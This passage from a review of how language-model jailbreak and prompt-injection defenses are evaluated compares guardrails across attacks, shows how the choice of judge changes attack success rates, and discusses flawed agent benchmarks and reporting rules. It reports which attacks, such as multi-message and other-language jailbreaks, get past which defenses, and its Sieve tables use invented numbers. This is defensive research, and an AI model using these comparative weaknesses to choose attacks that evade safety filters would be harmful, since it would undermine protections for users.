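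| Attack | SelfReminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (optimized prompts) | 16% (5) | 99% (2) | 100% (1) | 98% (3) | 90% (4) |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 0% (5) | 56% (2) | 100% (1) | 33% (3) | 23% (4) |
| PAP (persuasion) | 1% (5) | 33% (3) | 100% (1) | 2% (4) | 68% (2) |
| ActorBreaker (several messages) | 15% (5) | 21% (4) | 32% (3) | 65% (1) | 63% (2) |
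| MultiJail (other languages) | 78% (3) | 87% (1) | 20% (5) | 34% (4) | 86% (2) |

Hidden State Guard came first against 11 of the 13 attacks on this model, third against ActorBreaker and last against MultiJail. A paper could test it against only those 11 attacks, a long list by the standards of this field, and report that it ranked first every time.

How well a defense worked depended as much on the model as on the attack. SelfReminder stopped none of DrAttack's successes on Mistral but all of them on Llama-3-8B, and it stopped 1% of PAP's successes on Mistral but 94% on Llama. The measure counts only attacks that succeed without the defense, so a high score can reflect a small benefit. SelfReminder stopped all of Best-of-N's successes on Llama, but that attack had succeeded only 11% of the time without the defense.

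The ranking of defenses can change again when usefulness, response time and text use are measured. Xu and colleagues say that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measured attacks only by attack success rate (ASR), though their table shows 18. They found that Aligner added about 30 seconds to a response and CircuitBreaker about 0.2 seconds. In PandaGuard, Shen and colleagues found that no defense was best on every measure. Defenses typically reduced ASR by a third to a half, but some made the model's answers up to 25% worse on a test of general quality. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt, used up to five times as much text.

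Combining several measures into one score requires deciding how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to five: delay, memory use, refusals of harmless requests, attack success rate (ASR), and the share of attacks that the guardrail itself failed to flag. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before deciding, had the lowest average ASR (13.5%) when it checked prompts, but came last of 13 on the combined score because it was slow and used a lot of memory.

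The version of GuardReasoner that checks answers ranked 11th, behind a filter that blocks odd-looking text, even though the filter barely changed the average ASR (23.9%, compared with 23.7% for no guardrail). The same version of GuardReasoner ranks first if only ASR and refusals of harmless requests count, weighted equally. A company running a guardrail on spare hardware could reasonably choose different weights from one running it on a phone, so the combined ranking can't show which guardrail is best for both.

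The ranking of guardrails also depends on whether they are judged by their average ASR or by the attack that works best against each one. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages and adapts as it goes, succeeded at least 85% of the time against 12 of the 13 guardrails and 64% of the time against the other, GradientCuff. GradientCuff was the strongest by the second measure, although three other guardrails had lower average ASRs.

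A guardrail can make some attacks more successful. SmoothLLM makes small changes to a prompt, which disrupt GCG's optimized string, and it reduced GCG's ASR from 13% to 2%. But ActorAttack, a multi-message attack, succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% without it. The average ASR with SmoothLLM was 30.3%, higher than with no guardrail.

### When shared benchmarks disagree

These projects disagree on which defenses work, which suggests that they may not measure the same thing. Shen and colleagues found that paraphrasing, which rewords a prompt before the model reads it, was one of the strongest defenses, and that a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, was weaker. Chen and colleagues single out paraphrasing as having limited effect. In their results, paraphrasing and the perplexity filter have the same attack success rate, 27.5%, averaged over all 19 attacks.

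The projects used different models, attacks and judges, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The filters may also have had different thresholds. TeleAI-Safety reports only attack success rates in its main results, so they don't show how many harmless prompts each filter blocked.

The two projects do agree that judges are a serious problem. Shen and colleagues compared a judge that looks for refusal phrases with three language models acting as judges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the phrase-matching judge and the language models was only 0.07 to 0.13.

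Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score attacks on Vicuna-7B. For AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts through small changes, every judge measured an attack success rate (ASR) between 49% and 51%. For PAIR, in which a second language model refines the prompts, the ASR ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the judge. Changing the judge could also reverse a ranking. With GPT-5 as the judge, PAIR (97%) beat GCG (56%), but with HarmBench's classifier, GCG (67%) beat PAIR (18%).

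TeleAI-Safety averages its main attack success rates for Vicuna-7B over all 19 judges. This avoids relying on one judge, but it makes the result hard to interpret. One judge gave most attacks a success rate of 3% or less, including several that nearly all the others put above 70%. The average mixes different definitions of success with errors, so it doesn't estimate the success rate under any single definition.

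### Benchmarks that are too easy

A shared benchmark tests every method the same way, so a fault in the benchmark affects every result. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found such faults in benchmarks for AI agents, including AgentDojo. They built a simple defense, the Sanitizer, which uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from a tool's output before it reaches the agent.

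With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 57.7% of the time without a defense and 0% with the Sanitizer. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it fell from 83% to 74%. CaMeL, a much more elaborate defense, also had an ASR of 0%, but with it the agent completed only 54% of its tasks. (The figures for CaMeL come from its own paper, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce some of the rival results.)

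They argue that a benchmark the Sanitizer beats this easily can no longer distinguish good defenses from mediocre ones. They report flawed measures of success, bugs in the code and, most importantly, weak attacks. If AgentDojo's 949 security tests were independent, a perfect score would put the true failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the tests all used one style of attack, so the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the instructions differently.

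Two other benchmarks had different faults. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful whenever the agent uses one of the attacker's tools, even if the tool is harmless. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame this for the Sanitizer's remaining attack success rate of 16.3% there. Their abstract nevertheless claims perfect security on all four benchmarks they used. InjecAgent uses tool responses written in advance, so it can't measure whether the agent still completes its tasks, and a defense that deleted every tool response would probably get an excellent score.

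Bhagwatkar and colleagues released corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They also propose testing defenses in three stages: first with standard attacks, then with subtler ones, and finally with a language model that has information about the defense and revises its attack after each failure. Because the last stage is adaptive, two defenses no longer face identical inputs, but the procedure for finding attacks and the limit on its effort stay the same.

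Even without bugs, a benchmark can only test for risks its authors thought of. A January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks reported that 81% covered only predefined risks. There are also now so many benchmarks that authors can again choose the ones on which their method does well, which is part of the problem shared benchmarks were meant to solve. A catalogue from April 2026 lists 195 for safety.

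### Whether rising scores mean progress in safety

Scores on a sound benchmark may rise every year because safety research has made models safer, or because models have become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations.

They collected the results of dozens of models on standard capability tests and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one capability score. This method finds the weighted sum of test results that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models nearly always do better on the safety benchmark, and a correlation near 0 means that capability is little help in predicting the result.

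The correlations were high for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, but much weaker for some tests of social bias. On WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety, and they want safety researchers to concentrate on benchmarks where capability alone doesn't improve scores.

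A benchmark can be worth keeping even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation may also arise because the companies that spend the most on capability also spend the most on safety. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero. The method is better for judging who deserves credit for an improvement than whether the improvement is real.

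More capable models don't seem to be automatically more resistant to jailbreaks, at least among the models these projects tested. Xu and colleagues found that 13 attacks had an average ASR of 59.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), 16.8% on o1-mini (2024), and 61.8% on Qwen3-235B (2025), which is far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Shen and colleagues also found that newer models weren't consistently safer, and that some Qwen3 models did worse than older Qwen2.5 models. But they found that larger models of the same generation tended to be safer, which HarmBench's results didn't show.

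A model can also have a low attack success rate on a public benchmark because its developer trained it on that benchmark. Xu and colleagues tested models with HarmBench's requests, which were public before most of those models came out, so they ran two further checks. They concluded that exposure to the requests couldn't by itself explain why some newer models did better.

Defense papers can largely avoid crediting a defense for differences in capability by comparing the same model with and without the defense, since this keeps capability mostly constant. They still need to check that capability didn't fall. For example, R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, while a standard chat model built from the same base scored 6.5.

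### Picking the best of many machine-made methods

AI systems can now propose and test safety methods themselves, which makes selective reporting a bigger problem. A human team might try ten versions of a defense and publish the best, but an automated system might try hundreds, and its best result would then depend more on luck.

This effect grows with the number of methods and the noise in the test. Suppose a system tries 100 methods, each with a true ASR of 50%, on HarmBench's 100 validation requests. The standard error of each measured ASR is 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 results will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too low, so the winner will appear to have an ASR of about 37%. With 1,000 methods, it would be about 34%. Testing every method on the same requests makes the errors correlated, which reduces the effect.

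In practice, some methods really are better than others, so the winner's lead is partly real. If both the true ASRs and the errors are roughly normally distributed, the real part is on average

real lead = measured lead × T² / (T² + E²)

Here both leads are measured from the average method, T is the standard deviation of the methods' true ASRs, and E is the standard error of the test. If T and E are both 5 points, the top-scoring of 100 methods will appear to lead the average by about 18 points, and about half of that lead will be real. A real lead of 9 points still makes that method worth choosing, but reporting the lead as 18 points would be a mistake.

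A held-out test corrects this. The researchers choose the winner using the validation requests, then measure it once on requests they didn't use to choose it. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so on average the new result equals its true ASR. With HarmBench's 410 test behaviors, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

This works only if the researchers choose one finalist before running the held-out requests. If they run 20 finalists on those requests and report the best, they are selecting again. With 20 equally good finalists, the reported ASR would be about 4.6 points too low on average.

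Held-out requests can't reveal a fault that comes from using the same judge or model for both sets of requests. If a method wins because its answers confuse the judge, its answers will confuse that judge on the new requests too. If a method works only on the small model used for the search, testing more requests on that model won't show that it fails on others.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do alignment research, addresses several of these problems. It covers ten alignment failures, so a method can't look generally useful by fixing only one. It uses held-out tests to limit the effect of selection, and a separate audit of the model's behavior can catch side effects or gains that appear only on the original measure. It also tests methods on a larger model to see whether they still work outside the setting where the system found them. Each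 of these checks becomes less informative if researchers or the automated system use its results to choose the next method.

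## Proposals to require fuller testing

Even with shared benchmarks, each team that proposes a defense chooses which ones to run and which results to report. Several researchers therefore want conferences, journals or funders to set minimum requirements. Whether a requirement works depends on why results are missing, because it can make a team report a result it already has but can't provide the computers needed to run more tests.

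### Why authors leave gaps

Attacks on language models take a lot of computing. By Beyer and colleagues' count, the GCG attack with default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) and 500 backward passes (which calculate how to improve the attack) for each harmful request. The PAIR attack needs up to 60,000 forward passes plus judging. Running GCG alone against five defenses on four models, with 100 requests each, would take 512 million forward passes.

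Limited compute explains some gaps in testing much better than others. It can't explain why a team that ran six attacks never measured over-refusal, since that test needs only one response per harmless prompt. At 500 tokens per response, XSTest's 250 harmless prompts take about 125,000 forward passes, half of what GCG uses on a single harmful request. This comparison is rough because some passes take more compute than others. Scoring stored responses with a second judge also takes little compute compared with running an attack.

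Incompatible code makes fuller testing more work, because a team that wants a fair comparison often has to rebuild other teams' methods in its own setup. Shared toolkits should prevent this, but Beyer and colleagues say many researchers find them inflexible, unreliable or too complicated. Researchers also get little academic credit for maintaining a toolkit, so a team that adopts one can't count on continued support.

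Page limits can explain why a result is missing from the main table, but they are a weaker excuse for omitting it entirely, because leading AI conferences let authors add long appendices.

Abad and colleagues attribute some of the limited testing of backdoor defenses to pressure to publish quickly. Authors may also worry that reviewers will reject a paper over a bad result but not notice if the result is missing. A testing requirement is most likely to help when incentives cause the gaps, because authors gain nothing by omitting a result that reviewers expect every paper to report.

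### The harder standard for defenses

Requiring fuller testing could also do harm. Zhang argues in a May 2026 paper that reviewers already hold defenses to a stricter standard than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work across many models, datasets and adaptive attacks without making the model much slower or less useful. A defense paper's claim can also be refuted after publication if someone breaks the defense.

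If Zhang's argument is right, placing stricter demands only on defense papers could discourage people from writing them. This is a reasonable inference, but Zhang doesn't draw it and leaves open which changes to incentives would help.

Zhang's main evidence is a count of the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security. Of these papers, 644 were about attacks and 518 about defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of reviews. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the reviews' counts added up to 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.4 to 1. That ratio falls to 1.1 if one review of black-box attacks is left out, and rises to 1.9 if one review of certified defenses is left out instead.

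Attack papers outnumbered defense papers by 2.1 to 1 at security venues, but four leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) had more defense papers than attack papers. Strict reviewing may deter some defense research, but these counts can't show that it does.

Zhang's argument is a better reason to design requirements carefully than to reject them. Conferences could apply the same rules to attack papers, since Zhang also finds that many of them rely on weak controls and unusually favorable conditions. Conferences could also require authors to report a result without requiring a good one. A defense that stops half of all attacks could then still be published, as long as the paper reported which attacks it stops and which it misses.

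### What the guidelines recommend

The best-known advice comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which predates most defenses for language models. In it, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues told researchers to state a precise threat model, attack their own defense adaptively, report the model's accuracy when it is not under attack, and release their code and models. They also recommended checks that can expose a faulty test. For example, attacks should succeed more often when they are allowed to change an image more, and should always succeed when the changes are unlimited.

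They also recommended combining attacks example by example. Suppose one attack breaks requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks requests 31 to 70. Each has an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, but an attacker who can use both breaks 70 requests. A results table that lists each attack separately would not show this combined rate.

The NeurIPS conference checklist applies to machine learning in general. Authors answer questions on topics such as limitations, experimental settings, error bars and computing resources. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short justification. Organizers can reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but an honest "no" isn't by itself grounds for rejection. The checklist reveals some gaps, but it has no question about whether a defense was tested against an adaptive attack.

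Beyer and colleagues offer more specific advice for tests of language models.

| Part of the test | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Requests | Use the full dataset or, if that costs too much, a subset fixed in advance |
| Settings | Document the chat template, number format and handling of tokens |
| Attack effort | Compare attacks at the same cost or at the same success rate |
| Number of tries | Keep single-try and many-try attacks apart, and allow for the judge's false alarms |
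| Responses | Sample several responses under realistic conditions |
| Side effects | Always report over-refusal together with safety |
| Judge | Use several popular judges and check a small sample by hand, for example 100 responses |

These rules would make results easier to compare, but a paper could follow all of them and still test only one kind of attack. In their advice on backdoor defenses, Abad and colleagues consider the variety of tests more important than the number. They want authors to include easy and hard datasets, different families of models, and both old and recent attacks. TAR's 28 "adversaries" were less varied than their number suggests, because most used the same data.

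Abad and colleagues also want authors to tune every defense equally, repeat their runs, and report how each defense affects a model that has no backdoor. They propose a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to include. Authors could then compare a new defense with old ones without rerunning the old ones, but only if they tested the new one under the same conditions as the listed results.

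In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give benchmark designers a 37-item checklist, with each item marked as low, medium or high effort. Many of the items would suit defense papers too, such as listing the risks left out, reporting confidence intervals, and recording the exact version of the judge. The team reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and only 72 (34%) came with an explicit statement of what they didn't cover.

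As a trial, Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The benchmark met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. These counts are hard to interpret because the scoring has no "not applicable" option. For example, AIR 2024 lost credit for not testing groups of interacting agents, although it was designed to test single responses.

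A checklist also can't tell readers whether the numbers are right. One item calls for weighting results by how often people make each kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × (share of real requests of that kind)

For violent or extremist content, Yu and colleagues give a refusal rate of 80.6% and a share of 0.79%. The formula gives an exposure of 0.15%, but their table lists 1.15%. For sexual content, the formula gives 0.90%, but the table lists 0.12%. They may have put two results in the wrong rows, an error their own checklist wouldn't have caught.

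### Building the rules into shared tools

Software can enforce some of this advice. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolkit with 12 attacks and a companion package, JudgeZoo, with 13 judges. The paper's contact author, Tim Beyer, is also the first author of the guidelines above. The toolkit includes tests of over-refusal and separately records the computing used to find an attack prompt and to sample responses to it. JudgeZoo warns users when their settings for a judge differ from those in the paper that introduced it.

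The toolkit also corrects errors that few authors would notice. Some attacks search for strings of tokens that no user could produce by typing, because the model's software would split the text differently. Across 3,000 runs of GCG, the toolkit's filter caught 2% more of these impossible prompts than earlier filters, and 94% of the runs had at least one. The toolkit also reduces the changes in a model's answers that can occur when it processes several prompts at once. On one version of Llama 3.1, responses matched those from prompts run one at a time in 19% of cases with the standard code and 71% with the toolkit.

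An undiscovered bug in shared code would affect every paper that used it. *AdversariaLLM* also notes that few researchers have adopted earlier toolkits. The toolkit version it describes works mainly with open-weight models and assumes that a defense is part of the model, so the Sieve team, an obvious user, would have to write extra code to test a separate filter.

### Scoring papers against a code of practice

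Navaie proposes the most demanding set of rules, a code with eight principles. A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, using only the paper, its appendices and material its authors have linked to. Navaie scored eight influential papers this way, all published between 2017 and 2023. The last column gives the mean for all eight papers, calculated from Navaie's means for four groups of papers.

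| Principle | What a score of 2 requires, in brief | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and tests to check the work, or a documented reason for withholding them | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Failures as well as successes, with funding and conflicts of interest | 0.00 |
| Claims that fit the evidence | Clear measures and baselines, and at least one test of robustness | 1.00 |
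| Independent verification | A check by another team, or a release designed for such checks that others have used | 0.63 |
| Care of data and code | A versioned release with a permanent identifier and a named maintainer | 0.38 |
| Red-teaming | A stated threat model and systematic attacks, including those that failed | 0.50 |
| Accounting for uncertainty | A list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures, and a statement of remaining risk | 0.00 |
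| Relevance to decisions | What the result does and doesn't imply, and when someone should rely on it | 1.00 |

Three of the four groups averaged between 0.75 and 1 for independent verification, although Navaie writes that it scored near zero in every group. Only full reporting and accounting for uncertainty scored zero in all four. In Navaie's pilot count, none of ten papers cited an independent check. The verification scores are higher than that count might suggest, probably because papers earn partial credit under the code for releasing material that would make a check possible.

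A second person scored three of the eight papers and agreed with the first on 20 of 24 scores. This suggests that people can apply the scale fairly consistently, but Navaie chose well-known papers rather than a random sample. The papers were also written years before the rules existed.

The requirements grow with the importance of the claim. For exploratory work, authors only need to label their conjectures, keep a short list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If the Sieve team presented its filter as an ordinary research result, it would also have to plan its analysis in advance, report its failures and release what others need to repeat the work. If the team claimed that the filter reduced the risk of a catastrophe, it would need a red-team report and a check by another team. A company that used the results to justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight principles,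 with documented exceptions for dangerous information.

### A coverage table for one paper

None of these proposals specifies exactly which tests a particular paper must report. A minimum coverage table could do this. Before the main tests, authors would list every test their claim depends on. The paper would then give a result for each one or explain why it was left out. It would also report any other tests the authors ran, even if the results were unfavorable.

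Suppose a paper claims that its defense, Sieve, reduces text jailbreaks of two chatbots. The paper compares Sieve with no defense and with the strongest rival defense, tuned with equal effort. It tests 100 harmful requests and averages the results over both chatbots. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Required test | No defense | Sieve | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, role-play attack | 40% | 4% | 9% |
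| ASR, translation attack | 22% | 19% | 8% |
| ASR, attack over several messages | 55% | 48% | 45% |
| ASR, adaptive attack with 50 tries per request | 90% | 62% | 66% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 81% | 80% | 80% |

The original Sieve paper could have printed only the first row and reported a clear win. The full table shows that Sieve hardly helps against translation attacks and refuses five times as many harmless requests as its rival. Its 4-point lead against adaptive attacks could easily be due to chance. Sieve may still be useful where role-play attacks are common, but the full results don't support a claim that it is better in general.

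This table requires 36 measurements, including 24 attack success rates and 12 results for over-refusal and ordinary tasks. The original paper had 30, across five defenses and three attacks. The new table covers fewer competing defenses but gives a buyer more of the information they would want. It could still take much more work overall, mainly because someone has to design an adaptive attack for each defense.

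The reasons for omissions need scrutiny as well.

| Omitted test | Stated reason | Is the reason good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with images | Sieve reads only text | Yes, because the claim covers only text |
| Two larger models | The team can't afford them | Yes, if the authors give the estimated cost and make no claim about larger models |
| Attacks that use a model's internals | The attacker can't see inside the system | Only partly, because an attacker can develop a prompt on an open model and reuse it |
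| Three older rivals | There was no space | No, because the results could go in an appendix |

A reviewer can use the second table to challenge an excuse for leaving out a test, which is harder when the paper doesn't mention the test. But neither table would reveal a test that the authors ran and didn't disclose.

### Predicting the missing results

Another approach is to leave most combinations of model and benchmark untested and estimate their scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did this using published scores of AI models. After merging near-duplicates, they had 4,177 scores for 181 models and 304 benchmarks, or 7.6% of the possible combinations. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, which left 2,604 scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, or 23.3% of the remaining combinations. Their accuracy figures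 come from this smaller, denser set.

Their method, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s to ln(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It then puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing score as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂)

The model's offset is how far its known scores are above or below average, and the benchmark's offset works the same way. The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. The program chooses them to fit the known scores as closely as possible, with a penalty for extreme values. It then converts the prediction back to the original scale.

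Two pairs of values are enough because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos analyzed the completed table and found that the main pattern was general capability. A weaker pattern separated benchmarks by subject, with long documents and coding toward one end and web search and competition mathematics toward the other.

| Test of the method | Result |
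|---|---|
| Half of each model's known scores hidden | Median error of 4.6 points |
| Scores on five selected benchmarks known | Median error of 3.9 points |
| New model, using only older models and five of its own scores | Median error of 4.8 points |
| Two models at least 5 points apart on a benchmark | Correct order 92.1% of the time |

The second and third results slightly understate the error, because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. For the second result, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also picked the five benchmarks using the same data they used to measure the error. Still, an error of 4 or 5 points is small enough for many purposes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that using different test software can change a score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points.

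The method works because most models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Defenses often don't, as the Security Cube results for five defenses and five attacks on Mistral-7B show. Suppose nobody had tested Hidden State Guard against MultiJail, the attack that uses other languages. Hidden State Guard's average success rate against the other four attacks was 83%. The other four defenses averaged 71% against MultiJail, and the average of all 24 known results was 54%. Using only the averages and offsets, without the conversion or the u and v values, the prediction is

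54 + (83 − 54) + (71 − 54) = 100%

The real figure was 20%. The full method might do better, but 24 results give it little information with which to learn the exception.

Such errors matter more when someone is trying to attack the model. Half of them are larger than the median of 4.6 points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the median partly because a few are very large. Someone choosing an AI model can tolerate a few bad predictions if most are close. An attacker, however, will look for the attack that works best, and the method may well have underestimated that attack's success. A newly invented attack is even harder to predict because there are no known results from which to calculate an offset.

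Prediction could still save a defense team money on the part of the grid that measures usefulness, because those cells are mostly ordinary capability scores like the ones in the study. The team could run a few benchmarks, predict the others and spend the savings on running attacks. It would need to check some predictions, because a defense may damage one ability and leave the rest intact. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions are less reliable for models that don't closely resemble any other model in the data.

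### Whether requirements change what researchers do

The evidence from machine learning is mixed. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encouraged authors to release code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters in a year. Because the checklist and the policy were introduced together, nobody can tell how much the checklist contributed. The audit of NeurIPS 2025 papers also suggests that the improvement was limited, because the released code appeared complete for only a few of them.

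Adaptive attacks became much more common in papers on image classifier defenses between 2017 and 2020, but many were too weak to expose the defenses' faults. A rule that merely requires an adaptive attack may therefore produce more weak ones.

Medicine has had such rules for much longer. CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996, sets out what a report on a randomized trial should contain. Turner and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies covering more than 16,000 trials for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, so the checklist may not explain all of these differences.

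Registration addresses selective reporting more directly, because researchers publicly declare their main outcome before they know the result. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Registration became standard for these trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because ordinary care also improved over the years, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

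Researchers who register a trial can still report different outcomes from the ones they planned. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, and found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter in 58. On average, each trial report included about five outcomes that had not been declared in advance. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. Registration did let outsiders find the discrepancies, which they can't do when a defense paper omits a result without saying so.

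Medical-style registration would be harder to apply in AI research. A medical trial takes years and involves many patients and doctors, so researchers can't easily run it in secret and register it afterward. The Sieve team could run its whole evaluation over a weekend, register only the tests that went well, and then present them as new. An outside group could prevent this by holding back some requests until the team had submitted its final version. The team also couldn't register the exact adaptive attack in advance, but it could register the attacker's budget and stopping rule.

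### Gaming, ageing lists and small budgets

Any requirement gives authors a reason to satisfy its wording with as little effort as possible. Navaie proposes seven safeguards against this, including random audits, a public place to report errors, and digital fingerprints that reveal whether someone has changed a released file. Even rare audits can deter cheating. If a conference checked a random 5% of papers, a lab that published ten would have a 40% chance of being checked at least once.

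Another safeguard is a lottery that selects some important safety claims for outsiders to verify. The lottery draws only from the two highest levels of claim, so a lab could avoid it by understating a claim's importance, although Navaie argues that the lottery would stop labs from doing this. A conference could prevent it by deciding each claim's level itself. The conference would also need people to do the checking, and Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for this work.

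Navaie also expects few labs to adopt the code on their own, because doing so would put them at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't. A conference rule that applies to every submission removes that disadvantage, at least among labs that want to publish there.

A fixed list of required attacks may be out of date within a year or two. Research on backdoors already has this problem without a formal rule, as it still relies heavily on old attacks and baselines. Conferences could instead require categories of attack, such as one in another language and one from the past year. That would keep the tests current but make papers harder to compare. A compromise is for every paper to include a small fixed set of attacks for comparison, plus recent and adaptive ones.

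Longer requirements may burden small research groups most. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets let such groups test ideas quickly, and that 50 requests can be enough to show a large effect. They cite evidence that 100 well-chosen questions can closely approximate a model's score on a test with more than 15,000. That result is for capability tests, and a sample that predicts an average well may leave out the unusual request on which a defense fails. But the additions that require the fewest resources, such as over-refusal tests and a second judge, also fill some of the most important gaps. Conferences could require these from everyone and expect resource-intensive attacks only when a paper makes broad claims.

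Beyer and colleagues also consider that better testing may not be urgent, because machine learning has often advanced despite flawed tests. Image generators, for example, improved rapidly while researchers used measures that did not match human judgment. But people can see whether a generated image looks better, while users of a filter cannot see which attacks it would miss and may learn about them only when one succeeds.
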